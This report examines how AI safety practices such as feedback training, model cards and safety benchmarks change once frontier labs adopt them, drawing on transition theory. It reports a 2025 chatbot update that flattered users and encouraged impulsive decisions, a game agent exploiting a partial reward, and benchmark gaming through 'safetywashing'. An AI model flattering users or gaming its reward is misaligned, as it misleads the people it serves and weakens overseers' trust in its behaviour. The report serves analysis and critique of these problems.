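# How AI safety practices change when frontier labs adopt them

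## How new practices move from small communities into an industry

AI safety practices are the methods and rules companies use to try to find, limit and report harm from their AI systems. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many safety practices that are now routine in the industry began in small communities of fairness researchers, nonprofit evaluators, safety teams inside the companies, and alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what people intend.

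The practices vary widely. Learning from human feedback means training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A model card is a short, standard document that describes a model's intended uses, limits and measured performance; frontier labs now publish longer system cards. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A responsible scaling policy sets out how a company will test for dangerous abilities and respond to what it finds, in some versions by pausing training or release. Outside evaluators test models they did not build. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity, and some labs use their work in pre-release checks.

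Each AI safety practice had a purpose before large companies adopted it, and adoption can preserve, change or remove that purpose. Something similar has happened in energy, transport and food, and historians and sociologists of technology have a theory of how it happens.

### Niche, regime and landscape

The theory is called the multi-level perspective. Arie Rip and René Kemp sketched it in the 1990s, and Frank Geels developed it fully in 2002. *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (Wesche and Hendriks, 2026) calls it the dominant approach in research on how societies move to cleaner energy, transport and food. The theory explains such changes by developments at three levels and how they interact.

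A niche is a small community in which people can develop a new practice while sheltered from ordinary market pressure. The shelter may be a subsidy, a research grant or a few buyers who have their own reasons to accept a worse and more expensive product. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, for instance, German farmers and anti-nuclear activists installed wind turbines that were still expensive and performed poorly, because they wanted to show that an alternative was feasible.

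The regime is the set of established rules, routines and incentives in an industry. Researchers now distinguish it from the physical system. In the electricity industry, for example, the system includes power stations and cables, while the regime includes regulations, engineering habits and shared ideas of what a power company is for. The landscape is the set of outside conditions, such as wars, recessions, elections and slow cultural shifts, that people in the niche or the regime can't control in the short run.

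A regime can last a long time even when better arrangements exist. Companies have already invested in factories and equipment, and decades of small improvements have made the old technology cheap and good. Engineers look for solutions where they have found them before. Customers have built their routines around the existing product, and suppliers and officials have known each other for years. Existing regulations often favor the incumbents, who lobby to keep them. Transition researchers call these effects lock-in, and they explain why a promising niche innovation can remain marginal in an industry for a generation.

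A full transition has four phases. First, pioneers experiment, with little agreement about what the innovation should look like. Second, the innovation gains a foothold in a small market and steadier funding, and one design becomes standard. Third, it enters the mainstream and competes with the existing system, usually amid disputes over prices, laws and how to describe the problem. Finally, it replaces the old system and becomes part of regulations, agencies, professional standards and people's sense of what is normal.

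Wesche and Hendriks trace much of this process in German electricity. In 1990 parliament passed a law that required utilities to buy renewable power at 90% of the retail price. It passed more or less by accident, while the government was busy with reunification, and four years later the environment minister, Angela Merkel, still thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4% of the country's electricity. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998 and guaranteed renewable producers fixed payments for twenty years. New entrants, including households and farmers, built most of the capacity; the established utilities produced only 6.5% of renewable electricity in 2010. In 2011 the Fukushima accident led the government to reinstate the nuclear phase-out it had just overturned. Renewables' share of German electricity rose from 3.6% in 1990 to 44.6% in 2022.

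### Timing, rivalry and four pathways

Critics complained that early versions of the theory described every transition as happening from the bottom up. In response, Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, classified transitions by two criteria. The first is whether pressure from the landscape arrives before or after the niche innovation is ready. The second is whether the innovation competes with the regime, because its makers want to replace it, or complements it as an add-on that solves a problem for the incumbents.

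An innovation shows rough signs of being ready to spread when one design has come to dominate, powerful actors back it, its price and performance have improved and are expected to keep improving, and its niches together account for more than about 5% of the market. Without outside pressure on the industry, even a ready innovation has little chance of displacing established practices.

Technological substitution happens when strong pressure arrives and a competing innovation is ready. Steamships were used for decades in ports and on inland waterways, and on subsidized British mail routes from 1838, before the Irish famine and the revolutions of 1848 sent masses of emigrants across the Atlantic. The Suez Canal, which sailing ships could not use, opened in 1869. Steam replaced sail between 1870 and 1890, even though shipbuilders had added masts and sails to keep sailing ships competitive.

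When an industry comes under sudden, heavy pressure and no substitute is ready, it goes through what Geels and Schot call de-alignment and re-alignment. Incumbents lose faith, several immature alternatives compete, and a new order eventually forms around one of them. Their example is the end of horse-drawn transport in American cities. Electric trams took over the street railways within about a decade. Which type of automobile would win was far from obvious in 1900, when Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars. Five years later, gasoline sales had risen to 18,699, while steam and electric sales had fallen.

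In a transformation, the pressure is moderate, the niche is immature, and the incumbents stay in charge while they change direction. In the 1850s, Dutch doctors found statistical links between filth and infectious disease and demanded that cities do something about overflowing cesspools. Only about 15% of the population could vote, and these voters wanted low taxes, so city governments just dredged some canals. It took industrial slums, Pasteur's work on microorganisms, a popular hygiene movement and a wider franchise to get The Hague to build sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam in 1914. The existing authorities built these sewers, after outsiders had supplied the criticism and some of the knowledge.

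The remaining pathway, reconfiguration, also leaves incumbents in place, and it starts with a small add-on. American factories installed electric lights and fans, then small electric motors to drive single machines. Motors supplied 5% of factory power in 1899 and 25% ten years later. Once each machine had its own motor, managers no longer had to line machines up along a shaft driven by a steam engine. They could rearrange the whole floor in the order of the work, which led to Ford's assembly line. If the factories had bought motors but kept their old layout, Geels and Schot would have classed the change as transformation. When a company adopts a safety practice as an add-on, the distinction to watch is likewise whether anything else in the company has to change as a result.

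The pathways were proposed as ideal types, and historical cases don't fit them exactly. The shift to sewers, for example, also involved replacing cesspools. A transition can also change pathways. As pressure slowly builds, an industry may move from transformation to reconfiguration, and then to other pathways.

### Organic food in the supermarket

Among the cases of transformation, organic food is closest to AI safety because established firms adopted practices that had a moral purpose. Committed green activists pioneered organic farming apart from the food industry. In the 1990s, supermarkets and other mainstream firms took lessons and practices from them. Geels and Schot treat the activists as front-runners whose routines gradually changed the industry's rules.

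In *Green Niches in Sustainable Development*, Smith (2006) concluded from the British case that a niche is more likely to influence the mainstream if the two are already somewhat compatible, but that this compatibility also reduces how much the mainstream has to change.

Supermarkets dominated organic sales in Britain, but *From "niche" to "mainstream"*, a comparison with Germany, found that they failed to meet demand because organic farming and supermarket retailing were structurally incompatible. Selling through smaller outlets did not solve the problem either. In Germany, where specialist shops prevailed, the shops could not handle large quantities, and the growing supply did not reach consumers.

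Then prices fell. The New Statesman reported that a tenth of Britain's organic farms stopped being organic in 2002–2003. Patrick Holden, chief executive of the Soil Association, which promotes and certifies organic food, spoke of a "silent cleansing" of small and medium-sized producers. On Holden's farm the price of carrots had dropped from 45p to 30p a kilo, and he had stopped selling them to supermarkets. By about 2006, according to the trade magazine The Grocer, Tesco had promised to pay organic dairy farmers' inspection costs for three years. It also planned to require organic suppliers to meet its own farming scheme, Nature's Choice, in addition to the organic standard, which others had set.

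Whether organic food succeeded depends on what one thinks it was for. Supermarkets brought it to far more people than farm shops could have, but they were much less good for the small farms that had started it. The industry adopted organic growing methods more easily than the goal of a fair living for growers, which is harder to certify and show on a label.

Established firms often take up some elements of a niche practice and leave others behind. Wesche and Hendriks call this translation, a term they credit to Adrian Smith's 2007 work. The term is neutral, because a translated practice may do more good in its reduced form than the original did in its niche, or it may have lost the element that made it work.

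*Reconsidering niches in transitions to sustainability* (Smith and Raven, 2012) explains which elements cross into an industry by looking at its selection environment, meaning everything that determines which practices survive there, including prices, laws, habits and professional standing. A practice can spread by becoming competitive in the existing environment, which the paper calls fit-and-conform, or its advocates can change the environment until the practice is competitive, which the paper calls stretch-and-transform. Organic carrots sold at supermarket prices are an example of fit-and-conform. The German law that forced utilities to buy wind power is an example of stretch-and-transform, because it changed what made a power source worth building.

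Newcomers who change an industry's rules can later lose those gains. Geels, Kern and colleagues (2016), in *The enactment of socio-technical transition pathways*, found that Germany's shift to renewable power had slipped from stretch-and-transform, where rules change to suit a new technology, toward fit-and-conform, where the technology adapts to existing rules. This happened after the utilities fought back and institutions changed. In 2017 the government replaced fixed payments for renewable power with auctions, which suited large companies. Renewable power kept growing, but on terms acceptable to the incumbents.

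The green innovations now spreading fast are mostly ones that fit into existing systems, such as solar panels and electric cars. Car sharing and agroecology, which require people and firms to reorganize, have stayed small. Wesche and Hendriks attribute this difference to the fact that modular technical changes are less disruptive and suit incumbents, consumers and politicians better. If the pattern holds for AI safety practices, those that don't affect a lab's training plans or release dates should spread quickly, while those that might interrupt them should spread slowly or in altered form.

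### Decoupling and safetywashing

Translation presumes that something real arrives in the company, if only in part. Two rival accounts of how practices weaken do not.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that doing so brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the structures help with the work. For example, a firm that posts no-smoking signs can cite them against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. When an expected structure would interfere with the work, the organization separates the two in practice, which is called decoupling. Managers inspect and evaluate less, and people rely instead on "a logic of confidence and good faith."

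Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, thought that the familiar gap between policy and practice had distracted researchers from a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. In the second kind, an organization faithfully does what its policy requires, but it is unclear whether the activity produces the intended result. Suppose a lab promises to test its models for dangerous abilities. If it skips the tests, the gap is between policy and practice. If it runs every test on schedule but the tests are too weak to reveal the danger, the gap is between means and ends, and an auditor who checks only for compliance will find nothing wrong. Bromley and Powell expected organizations with this second gap to grow more complex internally, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their core goals. A longer safety report or another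 version of a policy is therefore weak evidence of anything by itself.

A firm can adopt a policy and fail to carry it out, which is called decoupling, without anyone being cynical. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, decoupling was sometimes intentional and sometimes just emerged, so an unkept policy alone is not enough to tell whether anyone intended it.

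The other account comes from AI research itself. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses the term for presenting improvements in general capability as improvements in safety. In such cases, people carry out the practice and report the results honestly, but the results measure general capability rather than safety.

The study covers safety benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare models. The researchers first built a single measure of general capability. They gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the scores from each test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most across the models, and used it as the capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. Finally, after flipping safety scores where necessary so that higher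 always meant safer, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and computed how closely the two rankings agreed (the Spearman correlation).

Ren and colleagues treat correlations under 40% as low. For comparison, they note that the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skill, correlate at 81.5%.

| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
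|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts; used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resists machine-generated prompts that try to bypass its safeguards | −28.4% |
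| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A developer can raise the safety score on the benchmarks at the top of the table just by training a bigger model, while bigger models do worse on those at the bottom. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks inadvertently track general capability and the computing power used in training.

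The confusion can arise unintentionally from the choice of formula for measuring calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Let *c* be a model's stated confidence and *p* the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the average of (*p* − *c*)² plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks toward zero as the model becomes very accurate, whether or not it is well calibrated. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated at 20.1%.

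A warning from a benchmark's designers may not prevent misuse. BBQ, a test for social bias, has one part in which the correct answer is uncertain and another in which the text makes it plain. The designers included the second part for contrast, and it mostly measures reading comprehension (76.8% correlation with capability). Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have nonetheless presented results on it as safety metrics. These developers adopted part of the benchmark without following the guidance on how to use it, a small example of how a practice can change when industry adopts it.

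The study is limited to 26 models that were current in early 2024, a small sample for a correlation. A high correlation does not make a property worthless. If truthfulness improves with scale, users of larger models get truer answers, but the developer cannot cite the higher score as proof of extra safety work. The study also notes that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures anything worthwhile. It attributes safetywashing partly to corporate public relations, but also to researchers who present capability work as safety research to win grants, and to a habit of counting whatever a safety team publishes as safety. On this view, some safetywashing happens in the small research community before any company adopts the result.

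### The theory applied to frontier labs

Transition researchers developed these concepts by studying power grids, ships and food. Applying them to frontier labs is this report's own extension, and they carry less authority there than in those fields.

The niches are communities of fairness and alignment researchers, nonprofit evaluators, and safety teams within the labs. Grants, academic posts and protected budgets shelter them from the need to sell anything. The regime is the set of rules, routines and incentives by which frontier labs fund, train and release models. Labs are locked into it because they commit money to chips and data centers before they know what the next model will do, investors expect growth, customers build on the current product, and a rival's launch can upset any lab's timetable. The landscape consists of elections, wars, public alarm and major accidents.

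Most safety practices complement this regime. Labs publish model cards alongside their models, and red-teaming finds faults that a company would want to fix anyway. That points toward transformation, or toward reconfiguration if an adopted practice starts to change how a lab makes decisions. A promise to pause, however, competes directly with the regime's central routine of training and releasing ever more capable models.

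Geels and Schot's account fits AI labs poorly in several ways. The patterns they describe take more than fifty years to play out, whereas a lab can rewrite a safety policy several times in three years. Anyone judging an AI practice today may be looking at the middle of a process, as someone judging German wind power in 1994 would have been. Geels and Schot also don't count a change within a single industry as a system transition, which must reach users, policy and culture too, so a new procedure at half a dozen companies is a small change by their standard.

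The term "regime" is ambiguous even in the field it comes from. Critics asked whether the electricity regime meant the use of one fuel or the whole system of production, distribution and consumption, since a revolution at the first level can be a minor substitution at the second. The same problem arises with AI. Publishing a hundred pages of test results greatly changed how labs release models but barely changed how the technology industry raises and spends money. It is therefore sensible to choose the level before assessing a change, and for safety practices the relevant level is the decision to train, release or restrict a model.

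In AI, people in the niche and the regime also often work for the same lab. Holden could stop selling carrots to supermarkets and keep his farm, but a safety researcher who rejects a lab's terms has to leave and loses access to its models. The lab also sets the budget of the niche it is supposed to learn from. This has an upside, since Wesche and Hendriks report that incumbents who change course can speed up a transition with their money and skills. But they typically change course after pressure from governments, markets and civil society, which a team on the payroll cannot easily supply.

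The landscape is also not fully external in this industry, because a lab's own release can set off the public alarm that later puts pressure on it. The theory yields narratives of how events and actors combined, without dependent and independent variables, so it is not easy to prove wrong. It is useful for describing what happened to a practice but not for determining whether the practice still has any effect.

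### Four tests of a practice's force

A practice is defanged if it survives in name or form but can no longer change a decision. Four questions, motivated mostly by the theories above, help determine whether this has happened.

1. Does the practice fix a consequence in advance? If a company decides what a bad result means only after seeing it, the decision falls in the weeks before a launch, when every pressure of the regime favors a lenient reading.
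2. Can someone outside management trigger it? The people who run a company answer for its revenue and its place in the race. A safeguard that only they can set off depends on their acting against those interests at the worst moment.
3. Can outsiders check it? Decoupling thrives on confidence and good faith in place of inspection. Outsiders need enough access to see whether the company did what it said and, because of the gap between means and ends, whether doing so told anyone anything about the danger.
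4. Has it ever cost the company anything, such as a delay, a withheld feature or a lost customer? A rule that has never bound anyone looks exactly like a rule that cannot.

The last question needs the most care. A practice may have required no sacrifice because the danger has not yet come up, or because developers knew the rule and avoided trouble early. A delay may have had another cause that the company preferred not to mention. The tests also suit a scaling policy, which is a commitment that may or may not bind the company, better than learning from human feedback, which is a training technique. For that, the more important questions are what the company trains toward and who chooses. A foolish rule could also pass all four tests, because they measure whether a practice constrains the company, not whether the constraint is useful.

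A practice can change after it leaves its niche without losing anything useful. Early versions are often bad, and the second phase of any transition consists largely of discarding designs that did not work. A company that drops a misleading test, for example, has learned something. Outsiders may find it hard to distinguish this from a real loss, because in both cases part of the original practice disappears.

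Several kinds of evidence help show whether a company changed a practice because it learned something or because the practice was inconvenient. Timing is the most telling. A revision made before a rule applies to any of the company's products is more likely to reflect learning than one made in the month when the rule would have stopped a launch. If the company did learn something, there should also be a finding, preferably published, that the old version failed at its purpose, and a replacement that works better. Replacing the Brier score with a pure measure of calibration error counts as learning in this sense, even though the new measure may make the model look worse. It also helps to know whether the people who devised the practice accept the change, although they may be attached to their own design, and those the company employs are not independent. Honest corrections should sometimes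 make a practice more burdensome. If every revision over several years makes it less burdensome for the company, it is hard to believe that learning is the whole explanation, however good the reasons offered for each one.

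## Learning from human feedback, a safety method that became a product method

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and the training program adjusts the system to score higher next time. By 2017 researchers had used it to master the board game Go, where the rules define winning. Most useful tasks come with no such formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and four colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer can write a simple formula that roughly matches good cooking, but the robot will often maximize its score without doing what the engineer wanted. The researchers connected this problem to a larger worry in alignment research, that the objectives of AI systems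 might differ from what people value.

The researchers had people judge the behavior and had the computer infer the reward formula from those judgments. People can often recognize a good result even when they can't demonstrate or define one. But people can't watch thousands of hours of practice, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgments and used its predictions as the reward.

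The program took two clips, each a second or two long, from the system's attempts. A contractor watched both and picked the better one, typically within five seconds. The program then fitted the reward model to all the choices so far, and the system practiced using the updated model. The cycle then repeated with new clips.

The reward model gives every clip a score, *r*. For two clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

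*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is −ln *P* of whichever clip the person actually chose, summed over all comparisons. Only the difference between the two scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess.

The same formula works for text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, used the example of explaining the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Suppose answer A says that people went to the Moon and sent back pictures, while answer B discusses gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. An untrained reward model might score A at 1 and B at 2, which predicts a 27% chance that the person will prefer A. The person picks A, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If training moves the scores to 2 for A and 0.5 for B, the predicted chance rises to 82% and the loss falls to 0.20. After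 training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. Results on Atari games were more mixed. One failure, which foreshadowed later problems, occurred when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced endless rallies.

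Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that most machine learning researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. Christiano never expected the simple version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be enough, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions, and a system could behave well until it can do serious damage. The plan was to get the basic method working and then build on it, for example by having AI assistants help the human judges.

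### InstructGPT

The basic method was put to commercial use first. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, predicted what text would come next on a web page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to make it do what users asked instead. They hired about 40 contractors, screened for how they handled sensitive material, and drew most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers.

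The training had three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on these pairs with the loss given above. Finally, they trained the language model against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels.

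A model that trains for long against an imperfect reward model tends to find answers that score well and are bad. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the quantity to maximize was

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)]

where *π* is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, *π*₀ is the probability under the imitation-trained model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer a hundred times as likely as before, the penalty is about 4.6*β*, and the answer has to earn at least that much extra reward to be worth it.

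Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, 85% of the time when comparing it with the equally large GPT-3, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

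The judges were mostly the same people whose preferences had shaped the model, which would normally make the result suspect, but a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. The safety results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on the tests of social bias.

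The method was commercially attractive because it took little computing and improved performance on customer-style tasks more than making the model a hundred times larger would have. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for developers who paid to use its language models. In the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike called this the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. They also wrote that the training in a sense "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

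The researchers had worked to make the method easy to adopt. At first the training lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss they called an alignment tax, and they removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues explained why this mattered: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." This is fit-and-conform, with researchers inside the niche adapting the method themselves. A lab that wanted only a better product would have had good reason to use it.

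### Safety work or a commercial accelerator

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people who worry about AI argued over whether RLHF had done more harm than good. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes the case against it. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that alignment work makes powerful AI acceptable to consumers, governments and the media, which brings in money and talent and speeds up the race to build systems far more capable than people. RLHF is his main example. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, RLHF made ChatGPT polite, and ChatGPT's success helped set off the race. Nielsen thinks such systems are dangerous because of the power they confer, whoever controls them, and he expects armies and criminals to adapt the same techniques to their own ends.

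Christiano had defended the work two years earlier. He argued that warnings about speculative failures of RLHF persuade few people if nobody has built it and seen it fail. Having the basic method also let researchers study its faults in real systems, he said, and most of the more ambitious proposals need the same machinery. He answered the charge that the work had accelerated AI by saying that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that imitation of good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, with a more abrupt catch-up later. He compared keeping AI unhelpful in order to slow it down to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes stay painful and unpopular.

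One critic replied under the post that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and that RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought the convenient chat window and the public's ignorance of recent progress explained more of that success. Once they gave estimates, they disagreed less than it had seemed, though neither had much to base the numbers on. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

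The disagreement is largely about whether imitation alone would have given OpenAI as good a product. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had been through only the imitation step, and contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This considerable advantage is some evidence against the view that RLHF hardly mattered to the product, although later imitation-trained models may have narrowed the gap. The result is weak evidence about timing, since a rival could have found the same advantage a year later.

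Christiano and Nielsen agree on more than the dispute suggests. Christiano rejected the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, and wanted researchers to show which important failure their work addresses. Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces many problems in the short run, but asks of any safety work whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. RLHF fairly clearly made the companies more powerful, because it gave them a product as well as giving their safety researchers a result the companies valued.

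### Whose approval

In the 2017 experiments, a contractor read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and judged clips against it. Several groups influenced what InstructGPT learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts. During training the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation the researchers ranked truthfulness and harmlessness higher. Ouyang and colleagues also anticipated that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people might not want.

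By 2025 OpenAI had such a platform of its own. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On April 24 and 25 the company updated GPT-4o, the default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

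OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. OpenAI's training combined several reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for model behavior, and liked by users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

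The checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the users' response. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, people in the trial were more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI chose, and the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to that version and set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy.

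This was foreseeable, since a researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021 and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a warning that the method "does whatever it has learned makes you hit the 'approve' button." The flattering chatbot exploited a reward that captured only part of what is good for a user, much as the Pong player had exploited a reward model that captured only part of the goal.

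After the withdrawal, OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

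Human approval is now one of several signals used in training. In May 2025 OpenAI described starting with ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applying a mix of reward signals that included user ratings. Labs change these methods often, so the balance may well be different in late 2026. But someone still has to choose the signals and decide how much each one counts, as OpenAI did in 2025.

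### What feedback training can and cannot stop

Feedback training uses low scores to adjust the model, but no score requires anyone to halt training or delay a release. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. That promise could matter, but it is a separate rule added to feedback training, and OpenAI did not state a threshold for applying it.

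Contractors rank answers and users rate them, but neither group can make management act on those judgments. In April 2025 even the in-house specialist testers could only advise, and management overruled them. Users' complaints helped bring about a reversal within days, but that decision was also management's.

Outsiders can check how a released model behaves, and ChatGPT's users did so faster than OpenAI's own tests. But outsiders cannot see the reward signals or how much weight each one gets. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* argues that labs should disclose details of large training runs to auditors, partly so that outsiders can hold the labs accountable. OpenAI's account of the April update was unusually informative, but OpenAI published it after the harm and chose what to include.

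Labs pay for the contractors and computing that feedback training requires, and they get a better product in return. The withdrawal embarrassed OpenAI and took its staff several days of urgent work, but they were repairing a product that user feedback had helped to spoil. The episode doesn't show that feedback training ever held a product back.

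## Model cards and the system cards that replaced them

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a model card, a document that describes it. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. They presented the idea at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2019.

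Makers of electronic components supply datasheets that show how each component performs under different conditions. Machine learning had no such custom, and people often learned of a model's faults by encountering them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women.

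### The original card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections. Above all, they wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide poor performance for one group. If a model misjudges 2% of 900 photos of younger people and 20% of 100 photos of older people, its overall error rate is 3.8%, far below the rate for older people.

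"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also asked for results on combinations of groups, and used a 1976 lawsuit to explain why. Emma DeGraffenreid and others had accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in factory jobs, so separate statistics by sex and by race would each have looked acceptable.

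One of the two sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photos. In shortened form it reads:

| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for judging emotion |
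| Factors | Gender and age group, as annotators judged them from the photos |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos (test portion) |
| Training data | CelebA (training portion) |
| Quantitative analyses | Many false smiles among older men; many missed smiles among men overall |
| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures; the researchers inferred no new information about them |
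| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or not male |

A buyer can tell from this that the model may be adequate for an app that collects happy moments from a photo library but is a poor choice for a varied public, and that further training on pictures of older men might help. The other sample card covers a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The tool's first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian," as some users had already found. Its developers had evened out the results by the fifth version. Mitchell and colleagues thought a card at every launch might help such teams catch these faults earlier. They also hoped people harmed by a model would use its card to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators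 better than the people a model affects.

In proposing model cards, Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might keep training data and techniques secret, and asked in that case for basic facts about how the data was distributed across groups. They admitted that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. They meant the card to accompany a model after a separate review had found that the model's benefits outweighed its risks.

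Model cards were easy to adopt because they required little, and they spread widely among people who share models openly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 cards and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

### From two pages to 246

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with what it called a system card, where "system" means the model together with the filters, rules and staff around it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a study of what AI companies disclose, quotes OpenAI's explanation of how it enforced its usage policies. OpenAI used automated classifiers and human reviewers, and it warned, suspended or banned offenders.

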